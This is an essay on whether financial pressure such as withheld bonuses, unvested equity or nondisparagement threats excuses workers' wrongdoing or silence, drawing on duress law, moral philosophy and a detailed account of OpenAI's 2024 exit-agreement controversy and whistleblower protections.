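The limit also has some moral basis. We generally expect people to bear a financial loss rather than endanger others. The furniture company ought to scrap the failed sofas at its own expense, even if that ruins its year, and it would be strange if its accountant could avoid a smaller loss by putting the customers in danger. But this argument compares the loss with the danger, so it doesn't justify ignoring every financial loss whatever the offence. The New Jersey judges accepted that destroying property or a person's reputation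 could sometimes be a greater evil than a crime. They noted that the Model Penal Code would cover many such cases under section 3.02, a separate defence of justification for people who choose the lesser evil.

In the remaining cases, someone does harm to avoid a serious but smaller loss. Section 2.09 may excuse a person who does this to avoid a broken leg, but never one who does it to avoid losing a home. That distinction is hard to defend morally as a fixed rule, so we cannot infer from the criminal law that financial pressure never reduces blame.

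The words "unlawful force" also limit the defense to coercion by another person. In the textbook's example, an injured man is lying on a narrow mountain road. A driver can plead duress if somebody forces her to run over him, but not if her brakes fail and she runs over him to avoid going off the cliff, though she may be just as frightened.

### How philosophers explain the excuse

In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility", Frankfurt argues that pressure relieves its victim of responsibility only when the victim acts from a motive that is both irresistible and unwanted, which is also his test for coercion. The handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* draws out two consequences. First, the source of the pressure does not matter. If a man at a fork in the road goes right because an avalanche would kill him on the left, he is no less free if an enemy would start the avalanche than if it would happen naturally.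 Second, an offer can coerce. Somebody might long for fame, hate being moved by that longing, and be unable to refuse an offer of it.

On Frankfurt's view, Hana is responsible for the ledger entry if she thinks it over and decides that the rent comes first, while a colleague with an uncontrollable terror of debt might not be. The amount of harm makes no difference, whether the colleague mislabelled ten cushions or a thousand sofas. Frankfurt's theory is therefore more convincing as an account of responsibility than as a complete guide to blame. People can be responsible for a choice without deserving blame for it, because it may have been a good choice.

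In an earlier paper, Frankfurt described somebody who receives a threat but has already decided, for his own reasons, to do what it demands. The threat would have been enough to move him, but it plays no part in what he does. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Frankfurt held this person morally responsible, even though he would have submitted to the threat anyway. The same goes for a worker who stays because she loves the job, even if her mortgage would have been enough to keep her there. Frankfurt accepted that it may be hard to know which motive somebody acted on. The worker may not be sure either.

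In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace starts from the idea that holding people responsible means holding them to moral demands, which we should do only when it is fair. According to Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, Wallace thinks we can reasonably expect people to respond to moral reasons as long as they have the necessary capacities and an opportunity to use them. Brink and Nelkin agree with much of his account but object that it often fails to distinguish excuses from justifications and gives too little weight to a person's situation. A minor case illustrates the first objection. If it would be unfair to demand that Hana lose her flat rather than misdate one invoice, perhaps she does nothing wrong by misdating it and so does not need an excuse.

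Brink and Nelkin's own theory is that people are blameworthy only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. That opportunity requires normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise what is right and act accordingly, which a person may lack through insanity or immaturity. Duress reduces situational control without affecting competence. When Hana is threatened, for example, she is still sane and still understands fire tests.

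They say that duress excuses when the threatened evil is substantial but less than that of the wrongful act, and the pressure is more than a person "could or should be expected to resist". They depart from the Model Penal Code in thinking that hard choices nobody else has imposed can excuse in much the same way. Their example, from Aristotle, is a captain who throws valuable cargo overboard in a storm. On this approach, an illness in the family or a collapse in the job market could count in a worker's favour even if her employer made no threat.

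The theory leaves open how much it is fair to expect, which is most of what we want to know about Hana. Husak (2025) objects in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's version cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame. This is a bigger problem for judging colleagues who sincerely believe the sofas are safe than for judging people who already think the work is wrong and carry on.

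*Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (Nelkin, 2016) defends the idea that how much blame somebody deserves can depend partly on how difficult it was to do the right thing and how much they would have had to sacrifice. Difficulty and sacrifice don't always go together. A resignation letter takes ten minutes to write but may cost the worker a lot of money. Someone who dreads confrontation may find it very hard to contradict a bullying manager in a meeting, even if they would lose nothing by doing so.

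When the pressure is money, it seems better to judge how hard refusal is by what people would have to do without than by how much they would mind. If we judged only by how people feel, greed would become an excuse, because greedy people find it hardest to turn down money. The code's drafters avoided a similar problem by excluding temperament.

Gideon Rosen has suggested why someone who did wrong might still be completely excused. In Agule's summary, we require less than perfect moral commitment of one another, so people can meet our ordinary standard of decency and still act wrongly under enough pressure. We might admire an accountant who lost her home rather than misdate an invoice, but not blame one who misdated it to keep hers.

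### Does duress excuse or justify?

In 2003 the legal scholars Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argued that the criminal defence of duress is a justification, although most scholars had called it an excuse. Huigens disagreed in *Duress Is Not a Justification* (2004), and the debate continued with Bergelson's *Duress Is No Excuse* (2018). In *Decoding the Controversy Over Battered Woman Syndrome Evidence and Duress* (2025), Carter finds that some American jurisdictions treat duress as a justification and others as an excuse.

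One argument for justification, based on the code's own test, is that if a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in, it is hard to say what the defendant should have done instead. A related argument, from a court opinion reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that it is better for someone facing two evils to choose the lesser.

But the code allows the defence even for murder, where a defendant may have killed an innocent person to avoid a smaller harm. Many people would forgive a father who did that to save his daughter from torture. They would be much less willing to say that he acted rightly, or that a bystander should have helped him.

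Part of the dispute is about how much extra weight a worker may give her own losses. Let *L* be the loss she would suffer by refusing and *H* the harm her act does to other people, and suppose we can measure both on one scale. If everybody's interests count equally, the act is justified when *L* > *H*. But perhaps morality allows people to give extra weight to themselves and their families, counting their own losses *m* times over. The act is then justified when *mL* > *H*. If *L* = 10 and *H* = 30, the act is justified when *m* is 4, but when *m* is 2 it is wrong and the worker needs an excuse. Brink and Nelkin say that we cannot draw the line between justification and excuse until we settle how to weigh the evils, although they think some cases of duress will be excuses wherever the line falls.

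*Duress and criminal responsibility* concludes that duress is neither a justification nor an excuse, and Agule argues for a third kind of defence that covers some cases. His example is Abra, a mother in a peaceful country with few economic opportunities. After weeks of deliberation, she submits fraudulent papers to jump the queue for visas. Her children flourish, while other families wait longer.

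Agule thinks Abra is not justified, because the other children in the queue need the visas just as much. She also has no ordinary excuse, since she was calm and capable throughout. He thinks it would even be condescending to excuse her, as though what she did for her children were not really her own act. His own explanation is that attention is limited, so good parents, who are especially alert to their children's interests, will sometimes miss or underrate other people's. Abra's mistake comes from a trait we want parents to have, and Agule thinks this should count in her favour.

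This defence fits some workers well, such as a parent who stays in a bad job because her son has finally settled at school, but its limits are less clear. Hana's manager might say that he shipped the sofas out of devotion to his staff, whose wages depended on the sale. We want managers to care about their staff, but that would be little comfort to his customers. A defence like Agule's seems to need a limit on how much harm it can excuse.

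Whether a worker was justified or only excused affects what she owes afterwards. If Hana was justified in changing the ledger, she may owe the customers sympathy and perhaps some help. If she was only excused, she wronged them, and she ought to tell them which sofas to return once her rent is paid and the manager has no hold over her. The earlier pressure would not excuse her for staying silent after that.

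### Weighing the loss against the harm

How much a loss excuses depends first on its size, which is usually better measured by what the worker has left than by what she forfeits. Hana could lose her home over $20,000, while an engineer who gives up far more in unvested shares may find another well-paid job and live much as before. Dependants matter too, and criminal law partly reflects this, since a threat against another person can count as duress. The likelihood of the loss also matters, so a worker who thinks a refusal might get her fired has less of an excuse than one who knows it will.

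The loss then has to be set against the harm, including its probability. Suppose that each failed sofa has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fire during its life, and that for a sofa that passed the test the chance is 1 in 10,000. Shipping the batch then adds

500 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.45

serious fires on average. Hana's refusal might not prevent this, since her manager could change the ledger himself. If it has a 40% chance of stopping the shipment, it would prevent 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 fires on average. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of what she would be trading for prompt payment of her bonus. The bonus does not come close to justifying the entry, and it is hard to see it as a full excuse.

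The 40% should not count for too much. Otherwise, if the manager had six accountants who would all make the entry, each could say that refusing would have made no difference, and only the manager would be to blame for the fires. The chance of preventing harm affects how much good a refusal would do, but the person who made the entry still took part.

Criminal law has handled proportion inconsistently. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary, Hawaii's earlier statute excused a defendant only if the threatened danger was greater than the one he inflicted, which amounts to *L* > *H*. Wright objects that the test in federal cases does not compare the two at all. New Jersey tells jurors to consider both the threat and the seriousness of the crime, which seems closest to how people ordinarily assign blame.

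Even the threat of a huge loss may not excuse a worker who had another option that would have harmed her less. Hana could have asked her manager to put the instruction in writing, which might have made him think again. She could have telephoned the warehouse or reported the batch to a safety regulator. If one of these would have kept the sofas off the lorry with little harm to her, the threatened loss does not excuse her, because she did not need to risk it.

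The alternatives have to be real, though. The Supreme Court of New Jersey recognised that the authorities may be unable to stop someone from carrying out a threat later, and that it can be unrealistic to expect a victim to rely on them. Similarly, an anonymous report gives a worker little protection if only three people could have written it.

### Binds of the worker's own making

The last consideration is whether the worker foresaw the pressure. Owen, the engineer who is fourteen months into a four-year equity grant at an AI company, took the job voluntarily and read the vesting schedule before he signed. Suppose he then bought a house with payments that only this salary could cover. When he says he cannot afford to refuse, a critic will answer that he put himself in that position.

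The critic has some support. Section 2.09 denies the defence to people who recklessly exposed themselves to duress, and New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Duress*) has a similar exclusion. Brink and Nelkin, too, describe duress as a lack of fair opportunity that arises through no fault of the person's own. Fairness between colleagues also supports the critic. If two engineers earn the same and only one of them saves, the spender has more to lose by refusing. It would be odd to blame him less than the saver for the same act because of how he spent his pay.

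But a voluntary choice is reckless only if the person consciously ignores a substantial risk, and the code also requires that duress was probable. Joining a violent gang meets both conditions, but taking a mortgage on a good salary ordinarily doesn't, unless the borrower has reason to expect that his employer will ask him to do something wrong. It therefore matters what Owen knew when he took on each commitment. He was no more reckless than most homeowners if he bought his house while the company was still running all the tests it had promised, but his excuse is much weaker if he bought it the week after he learned that the company had begun to skip them.

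Almost every victim of pressure helped create the situation, if we look back far enough. People choose their professions and choose to have children. Toscano had been friends for years with the fraudster's brother. As Wright complained, courts set no limit on how far back they look, and hardly anybody would have an excuse if any earlier choice could cancel it.

A person's fault for getting into a difficult situation may be much smaller than the wrong they then do. Careless budgeting, for example, deserves less blame than causing a fire. The Model Penal Code partly reflects this by letting a person who was only negligent about the risk of duress keep that defence to crimes that require more than negligence.

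The code also treats justification more generously. According to Carolina Academic Press, even people who recklessly caused the emergency can sometimes use the lesser-evil defence. This makes sense because we want people to choose the lesser evil, however foolish they were beforehand. By the same reasoning, Owen's mortgage could weaken his excuse for staying without affecting a claim that he was justified in staying to repair the tests.

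The critic has a stronger case against what Owen did after his doubts began than against his decision to take the job. Once he had serious doubts, he could have started saving, looked for other work or put off buying the house. If he did none of this for two years, his excuse is weaker than it was at first. But those two years may also have worn him down. The code's drafters observed that "long and wasting pressure" can break down resistance better than a threat of immediate destruction.

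### One loss and two acts

Suppose Hana's manager now says that he will fire her if she does not change the ledger. The year still has a few days left, so if he fires her, she loses the bonus as well as her wages and probably her flat, unless she sues and wins. Resigning in protest would leave her about as badly off as refusing the task, or slightly worse.

She could still have a good excuse for not resigning, even if her excuse for changing the ledger is poor. If she stays, she helps keep a careless company running by sending invoices and paying suppliers. But the company could replace her within a fortnight, and her leaving would do little to keep the sofas out of people's homes. Some people would say that staying isn't wrong. If it is, the prospect of losing her home is more than enough to excuse it.

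When she changes the ledger, she hides the failed batch herself, and the warehouse ships it because of what she wrote. She still has as much to lose, but the harm to others is far greater, because the batch could start a fire in a family's living room. She may deserve less blame than her manager, who stood to lose only a sale, but the pressure only partly excuses her.

Whether the threat excuses her depends on the task. If he had told her to misdate an invoice, which would do little harm, the same threat would probably excuse her completely. If she refuses to touch the ledger but keeps her job because he decides to do it himself, she still knows where the sofas are going. What she would lose by resigning cannot excuse her for failing to phone the warehouse, unless she would lose her job for phoning too.

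## What did OpenAI's exit agreements threaten departing staff with?

Hana's employer held back $20,000 to get a longer notice period. OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned, worth far more than that, unless they promised never to criticise the company. The terms became public in May 2024, and former employees then leaked hundreds of pages of documents, so this threat is much better documented than most disputes between an AI company and its staff.

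The agreements discouraged departing staff from warning outsiders, but they probably kept few people in their jobs, because most staff seem to have learned the full terms only after they had resigned.

### From a general release to a lifelong promise

OpenAI gave its staff much of their pay in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. The papers that employees signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose even their vested units.

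A general release is usually an agreement to give up legal claims. A departing worker might, for example, promise not to sue over unpaid overtime in return for severance pay. An employee who read the equity papers carefully could therefore have expected to give up only the right to sue.

The document that OpenAI sent people when they resigned went much further. Besides a release, it contained promises not to recruit former colleagues or interfere with the business, an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, and a nondisparagement clause. Piper (2024), who broke the story on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. A former employee who signed in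 2021 would still have risked that equity by speaking to a reporter in 2024.

The secrecy also misled outsiders. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, both resigned in the week before Piper's article. Leike's first announcement was only "I resigned." People speculated for days, unable to tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because of a contract they were not allowed to mention.

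### Seven days, and then a different threat

Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on the leaked documents. One was a termination letter from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people. It told employees with vested units that, to keep them, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases the exit documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative answered that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, the company replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that it was "just doing things by the book". Unless some other term permitted the shorter deadline, OpenAI's representatives were demanding a decision in less than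 an eighth of the time that its own paperwork gave people to find a lawyer and think.

Most of them gave in. One who refused and took legal advice received new documents, in which OpenAI replaced its threat to cancel his units with a warning that he would not be eligible for "future tender events or other liquidity opportunities" if he did not sign. Tender offers were the only realistic way to turn OpenAI units into cash. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), the company had held three by then, in mid-2021, in the spring of 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024.

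The incorporation documents for Aestas, the holding company that handled the equity, gave OpenAI the power to carry out both threats. OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and choose who took part in tender offers. It could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". The company could use each of these powers at its absolute discretion.

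Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received a grant, they had to report its fair market value to the tax authorities as $0. This made people worry about OpenAI's power to buy units back, and they asked the company whether it could take their units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never required anyone to sell at $0. The filing need not have fixed the price of a later purchase, because a share in future profits can be worthless for tax purposes on the day of the grant and valuable later.

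Former staff had also seen OpenAI use its discretion against people who left. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only $2 million, usually months later. People who had joined competitors were excluded from the official offer and had to sell in separate transactions. OpenAI set these rules because it did not want former staff to delay the sale for current staff, and because it had to give every participant confidential financial information that it did not want competitors to see. Still, departing staff who knew how these sales worked had some reason to believe the threat.

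### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in future, although he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him.

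TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo himself found it hard to value, but estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are roughly right, everything else the family owned was worth about

$2 million × 15/85 ≈ $350,000.

He told people who offered to raise money for him that the family was doing fine, so he was not facing financial ruin. But few households would give up 85% of what they own to keep the right to make criticisms they have not yet worked out.

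When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he believed he was giving up his vested units. In a message to former staff on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so on those terms he kept his.

### Five weeks of concessions

OpenAI backed down in stages. After the first article appeared on 17 May, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

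The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him. This was awkward for anyone who might want to criticise him, because they would first have to tell him that the promise bothered them.

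OpenAI made a broader offer after the leaked documents appeared on 22 May. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, CNBC (2024) reported. It also promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of its former employees, not all.

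OpenAI still controlled tender offers. In the second half of June it issued a document that changed its rules for those too. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes the document.

| Threat or disadvantage | OpenAI's position by the end of June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Had never done it and never would |
| Shutting people out of tender offers for not signing | Had offered eligible former staff the same price "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure", and expected to continue |
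| Lower sales limits for former staff | Same limit for everyone, but current staff go first if people want to sell more than investors will buy |
| Separate sales for people who had joined competitors | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Forced purchase at fair market value | Would not enforce the term, and would revise its documents |

The assurance in the second row is the weakest, because OpenAI decided who was eligible and stated only an expectation, not a promise. Piper had asked the company to commit to not excluding anyone for criticising it or for refusing to sign. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the new rules, as CNBC reported them, included that commitment.

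In practice, former employees were able to sell their shares. Fortune (2024) noted that in the December 2024 tender offer, even the chief executive of Anthropic, a direct competitor, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he owned. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that in August 2025 current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. That was roughly six times OpenAI's valuation at the time of the controversy, which was a little over $80 billion. Someone who had refused to sign and been barred from selling would have missed the chance to sell at the higher price alongside former colleagues.

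### What the executives knew

The documents made Altman's apology harder to accept. He had signed the Aestas incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, thirteen months before he wrote that he did not know about the provision. Kwon had signed the termination letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team noticed it only about a month before the story broke.

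A year later, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal court to let them file a brief supporting Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, was still at OpenAI when the story broke and had since joined Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quoted Markov's declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the clause. According to Futurism, Altman had told a company-wide meeting that he didn't know about it, shortly before the papers with his signature came out. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including the company's commitment to its founding charter.

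Markov worked for a competitor, which gives some reason for caution, but he also told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, which could lose value if Musk won. A harder problem is that Altman may have signed without reading the clause, or may have forgotten it, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared for them. Markov's inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible.

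Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief, ruling that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues before her. She was deciding motions to dismiss parts of the case, and on such a motion a judge generally assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Her refusal was therefore not a finding that Markov was wrong. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but that trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not its exit agreements.

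Whether Altman knew about the threat matters more for judging him than for deciding whether staff were under duress. The representatives who wrote to departing employees on the company's behalf certainly knew about it.

### Did OpenAI coerce the people who signed?

On Nozick's account, OpenAI probably coerced most of the departing staff. People normally expect to keep equity they have earned. The prospect of losing it made refusing to sign much less attractive, and many signed for that reason. An employee who would gladly have promised silence for nothing would not count as coerced.

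OpenAI's representatives mentioned the equity to people who had just asked for more time, and very likely expected this to hurry them. OpenAI might reply that they were only warning people who could lose millions by missing a deadline. That would be a good answer if the company had no control over the loss, as when an accountant reminds a client about a tax penalty, but OpenAI had written the rule and could waive it for anyone, as it later did for everyone.

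Wertheimer's test is more demanding, because it depends on what the leavers had a right to. If the vested units belonged to them, threatening to cancel those units was like threatening to withhold Hana's earned bonus. Excluding leavers from tender offers is closer to the case where her company had always paid a bonus but never owed one. OpenAI had no general duty to arrange sales of its equity, and the papers let it choose who took part. It could therefore claim, on a rights-based view, that it was only attaching a condition to a favour.

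That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other defence, that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. If so, the man who received the second set of documents would have had the chance to sell anyway, and OpenAI threatened to remove it only to get his signature. That meets Lyons's definition of a coercive offer, which does not require the victim to have had a right to the benefit. On Frankfurt's account, the man was in OpenAI's power only if he needed the money to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and an engineer with another well-paid job might not have needed it.

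The same fact makes economic duress harder to prove. A court would ask whether the employee had any reasonable alternative to signing. Unlike Hana, a former OpenAI engineer might have been able to refuse, start a new job and sue if the company cancelled the units. The former employee who took legal advice got OpenAI to drop its first threat, and a judge could take that as evidence that people had a choice.

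The seven-day deadline left departing staff little time to discover that they could sue over cancelled equity, let alone pay a lawyer to assess the claim. The units had no public market price, so even a successful claimant might have spent years arguing about their value. A lawsuit also would not have restored the chance to sell the units in a particular tender offer. A court would probably look at each person's circumstances, and someone with almost all their savings in OpenAI units and no other job would have a much better case than a senior researcher whom three companies were trying to hire.

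The other requirement, an improper threat, is easier to meet. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a threat is improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under a contract with the person threatened. Obtaining a lifelong promise of silence through a term about releasing legal claims looks very much like such a breach.

### Can a company pay people with what they already own?

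A former employee might escape the promise without proving duress. A contract normally needs consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange for what the other gives. A company that only does what it already has to do gives nothing new. For example, if I owe you $500, I cannot buy your bicycle by offering to repay the debt.

According to Vox, the nondisparagement agreement listed the employee's already vested equity as the consideration for signing. If the employee already owned that equity, OpenAI was offering nothing in return for the promise, which would therefore not be binding. Unlike a claim of duress, this argument does not depend on how badly the employee needed the money.

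OpenAI's best answer is that employees never owned their equity unconditionally, because every employee had accepted it on the condition that they would sign a general release after leaving. The company was not bound to let them keep the equity until they signed, so it did give them something in return for the signature.

The strength of that argument depends on what "general release" means. If the term has its ordinary meaning, an employee could meet the condition by giving up legal claims, and OpenAI gave nothing in return for the extra promises. A departing employee with good legal advice might even have had a lawyer draft a release without those promises, signed it within the 60 days, and sent it to the company. But the argument would be much weaker if the papers defined a general release more broadly or let OpenAI choose its form.

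OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by offering something new, such as severance pay or a promise not to criticise the employee. Courts do not usually ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value, so even a modest benefit might have been enough. This is one reason the exception for mutual agreements matters. The former employees whom OpenAI did not release in May 2024, because their agreements were mutual, would find it hardest to argue that they had received nothing for their silence.

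### The case for enforcing the terms

Delaware, where OpenAI's main companies are organised, has recently become more willing to enforce agreements under which people lose money for what they do after leaving. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, six partners left a financial firm and went on to compete with it. Their partnership agreement entitled them to instalments over the next four years provided they did not compete, and the firm refused to pay. The lower court asked whether the restriction was reasonable, as it would for an ordinary ban on competing, and ruled for the partners. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024, distinguishing between forbidding people to compete and making a payment depend on their not competing. The partners had been free to work wherever they liked if they accepted the loss. The court held that such bargains should be enforced except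 where there is unconscionability, bad faith or some other extraordinary circumstance.

In December 2024, the same court confirmed in *LKQ v. Rutledge* that the rule is not limited to partnerships. A plant manager had received restricted stock units and then joined a competitor, and the former employer wanted the proceeds back.

OpenAI could argue that it never stopped anyone from speaking, since former employees who criticised it would only lose a benefit that had always been conditional. They were also highly paid professionals who could have hired a lawyer before they joined. There is some reason to hold such people to what they sign. If courts rewrote equity agreements whenever the conditions proved unwelcome, companies would be less willing to pay staff in equity, which would hurt employees who were happy with the conditions.

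The partners in *Cantor Fitzgerald* had agreed in advance to the condition that cost them the money, whereas OpenAI's employees had agreed to sign a general release, and most learned what the company meant by it only when they were leaving. The Delaware cases therefore help OpenAI defend the 60-day condition more than the promise it added afterwards. The exception for bad faith might also apply to a company that gave people seven days to sign a secret agreement when its letter allowed them 60.

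The employees could also try to use the law of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Many people who live and work in the state can void a term that was imposed as a condition of employment if it would deprive them of California law's protection in disputes arising there. That law voids a release if the employer demanded it before paying wages that were due. It is uncertain whether vested equity counts as wages. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options did not count under a neighbouring section of California's Labor Code. Other laws limit what a nondisparagement agreement can stop people from reporting, whatever they received for signing it.

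Several employment lawyers questioned OpenAI's conduct, though they were commenting only on press reports and leaked documents. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" with its tender offers, but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their equity.

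OpenAI probably could not have enforced the added promise of silence against people who received nothing new in return. It would have had a better chance of defending its control over tender offers. A test case is unlikely because the company has publicly released former staff from the promise. If it now sued someone it had released, that person could argue that they relied on the release when they spoke.

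### A threat that was never carried out

OpenAI insisted throughout that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and nobody has shown this to be false. A former employee who never lost any units has no lost units to claim for. But this does not show that nobody was coerced. If every departing employee had signed because of the threat, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel any equity.

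The record would be better evidence if many people had refused to sign and kept their units. OpenAI's statement implies that some did, since it claimed never to have taken equity away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Kokotajlo's case is little help here, because OpenAI dropped the threat on 23 May, before he could have missed a 60-day deadline. He left in April, so 60 days from his departure would have ended between 31 May and 29 June. We cannot know what OpenAI would have done if the story had stayed secret until July.

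Departing employees had even less evidence of whether OpenAI would carry out its threat. An employee with $2 million in vested units who thought there was a 30% chance of losing them if she refused to sign would have faced an expected loss of $600,000 from refusing. If she had known that the company always backed down, the expected loss would have been close to zero. She could most easily have found out by asking people who had left before her, but those who had signed were barred from acknowledging that the agreement existed. The ban on disclosure thus helped make the threat effective even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out.

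Anderson's comparison between a man with a gun and a child with a water pistol raises the possibility that OpenAI had less power than it appeared to have, if a court would have ordered it to restore the units. The company still had real power, because it kept the records of who owned what and decided who could sell. It could have cancelled the units first and left the former employee to sue, even if a judge might eventually have reversed the cancellation.

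Someone who left in 2020 and kept quiet because of the agreement was not free to criticise OpenAI for about four years, until the May memo restored that freedom. They missed the chance to speak while OpenAI released ChatGPT and its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, when a former insider's opinion could have been especially useful to the public.

The memo did not immediately reassure everyone. In late May a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and under what circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC reported on the email on 11 June.

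## Does a nondisparagement agreement excuse silence?

OpenAI released most of its former staff from their nondisparagement terms in May 2024, but they still had to keep other promises, including confidentiality. People often call all these agreements "NDAs", which makes it hard to tell what a silent former employee has promised.

### Three promises

Paul, the engineer who has already resigned, believes his old company is about to release a model without running tests it had promised. Suppose he has made the company three promises.

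A confidentiality agreement forbids a worker to reveal what the company keeps private, such as its code, unpublished test results or the minutes of a meeting where a manager cancelled tests. The worker can still give an opinion of anything public. If the company publishes a safety report that leaves out the cancelled tests, the worker may point out the omission and call the release reckless.

A nondisparagement agreement forbids that remark, even if it is true and based only on the published report. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's version, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way likely to harm the company's reputation. Paul could still discuss AI safety in general. He could perhaps describe the report in neutral words, but he would have to guess what the company's lawyers would call derogatory.

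The last promise is to keep the agreement secret. Paul could not even tell a journalist that a contract prevents him from commenting. This promise protects no trade secret, and it misleads outsiders, as it did after the resignations from OpenAI. Suppose 40 people left a company with serious complaints, and each would normally have had an even chance, independently of the others, of speaking publicly. The chance that all 40 would stay quiet is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. Outsiders who heard nothing and did not know about the contract could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone had a complaint.

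Confidentiality may restrain people with inside knowledge more than nondisparagement does. In a comment on the same web page, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued that almost any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company would reveal confidential information. The nondisparagement clause therefore matters only for criticism based on public facts. The commenter had signed OpenAI's agreement but did not remember ever worrying about a financial penalty. The commenter was more concerned about keeping a reputation for honouring agreements, so that AI companies would trust METR's staff with confidential information, and about the companies' informal power, for example to make life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

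This is one person's experience, but a dispute in October 2026 was also about confidentiality. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that three fired employees said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. More than two years earlier, OpenAI had promised to drop nondisparagement from its standard exit papers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

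### What a contract cannot forbid

Some laws protect people who report wrongdoing, whatever they have signed. One bill in the table had not passed Congress as of August 2026, when its supporters last described it.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| *McLaren Macomb* (US) | Employees who are not supervisors | Working conditions, to colleagues and others |
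| SB 53 (California) | Staff of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Current and former workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, to the employer or the authorities, and sometimes to the public |
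| Employment Rights Act (UK) | Workers, including those who have left | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, with stricter conditions for going to the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | AI workers | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public |

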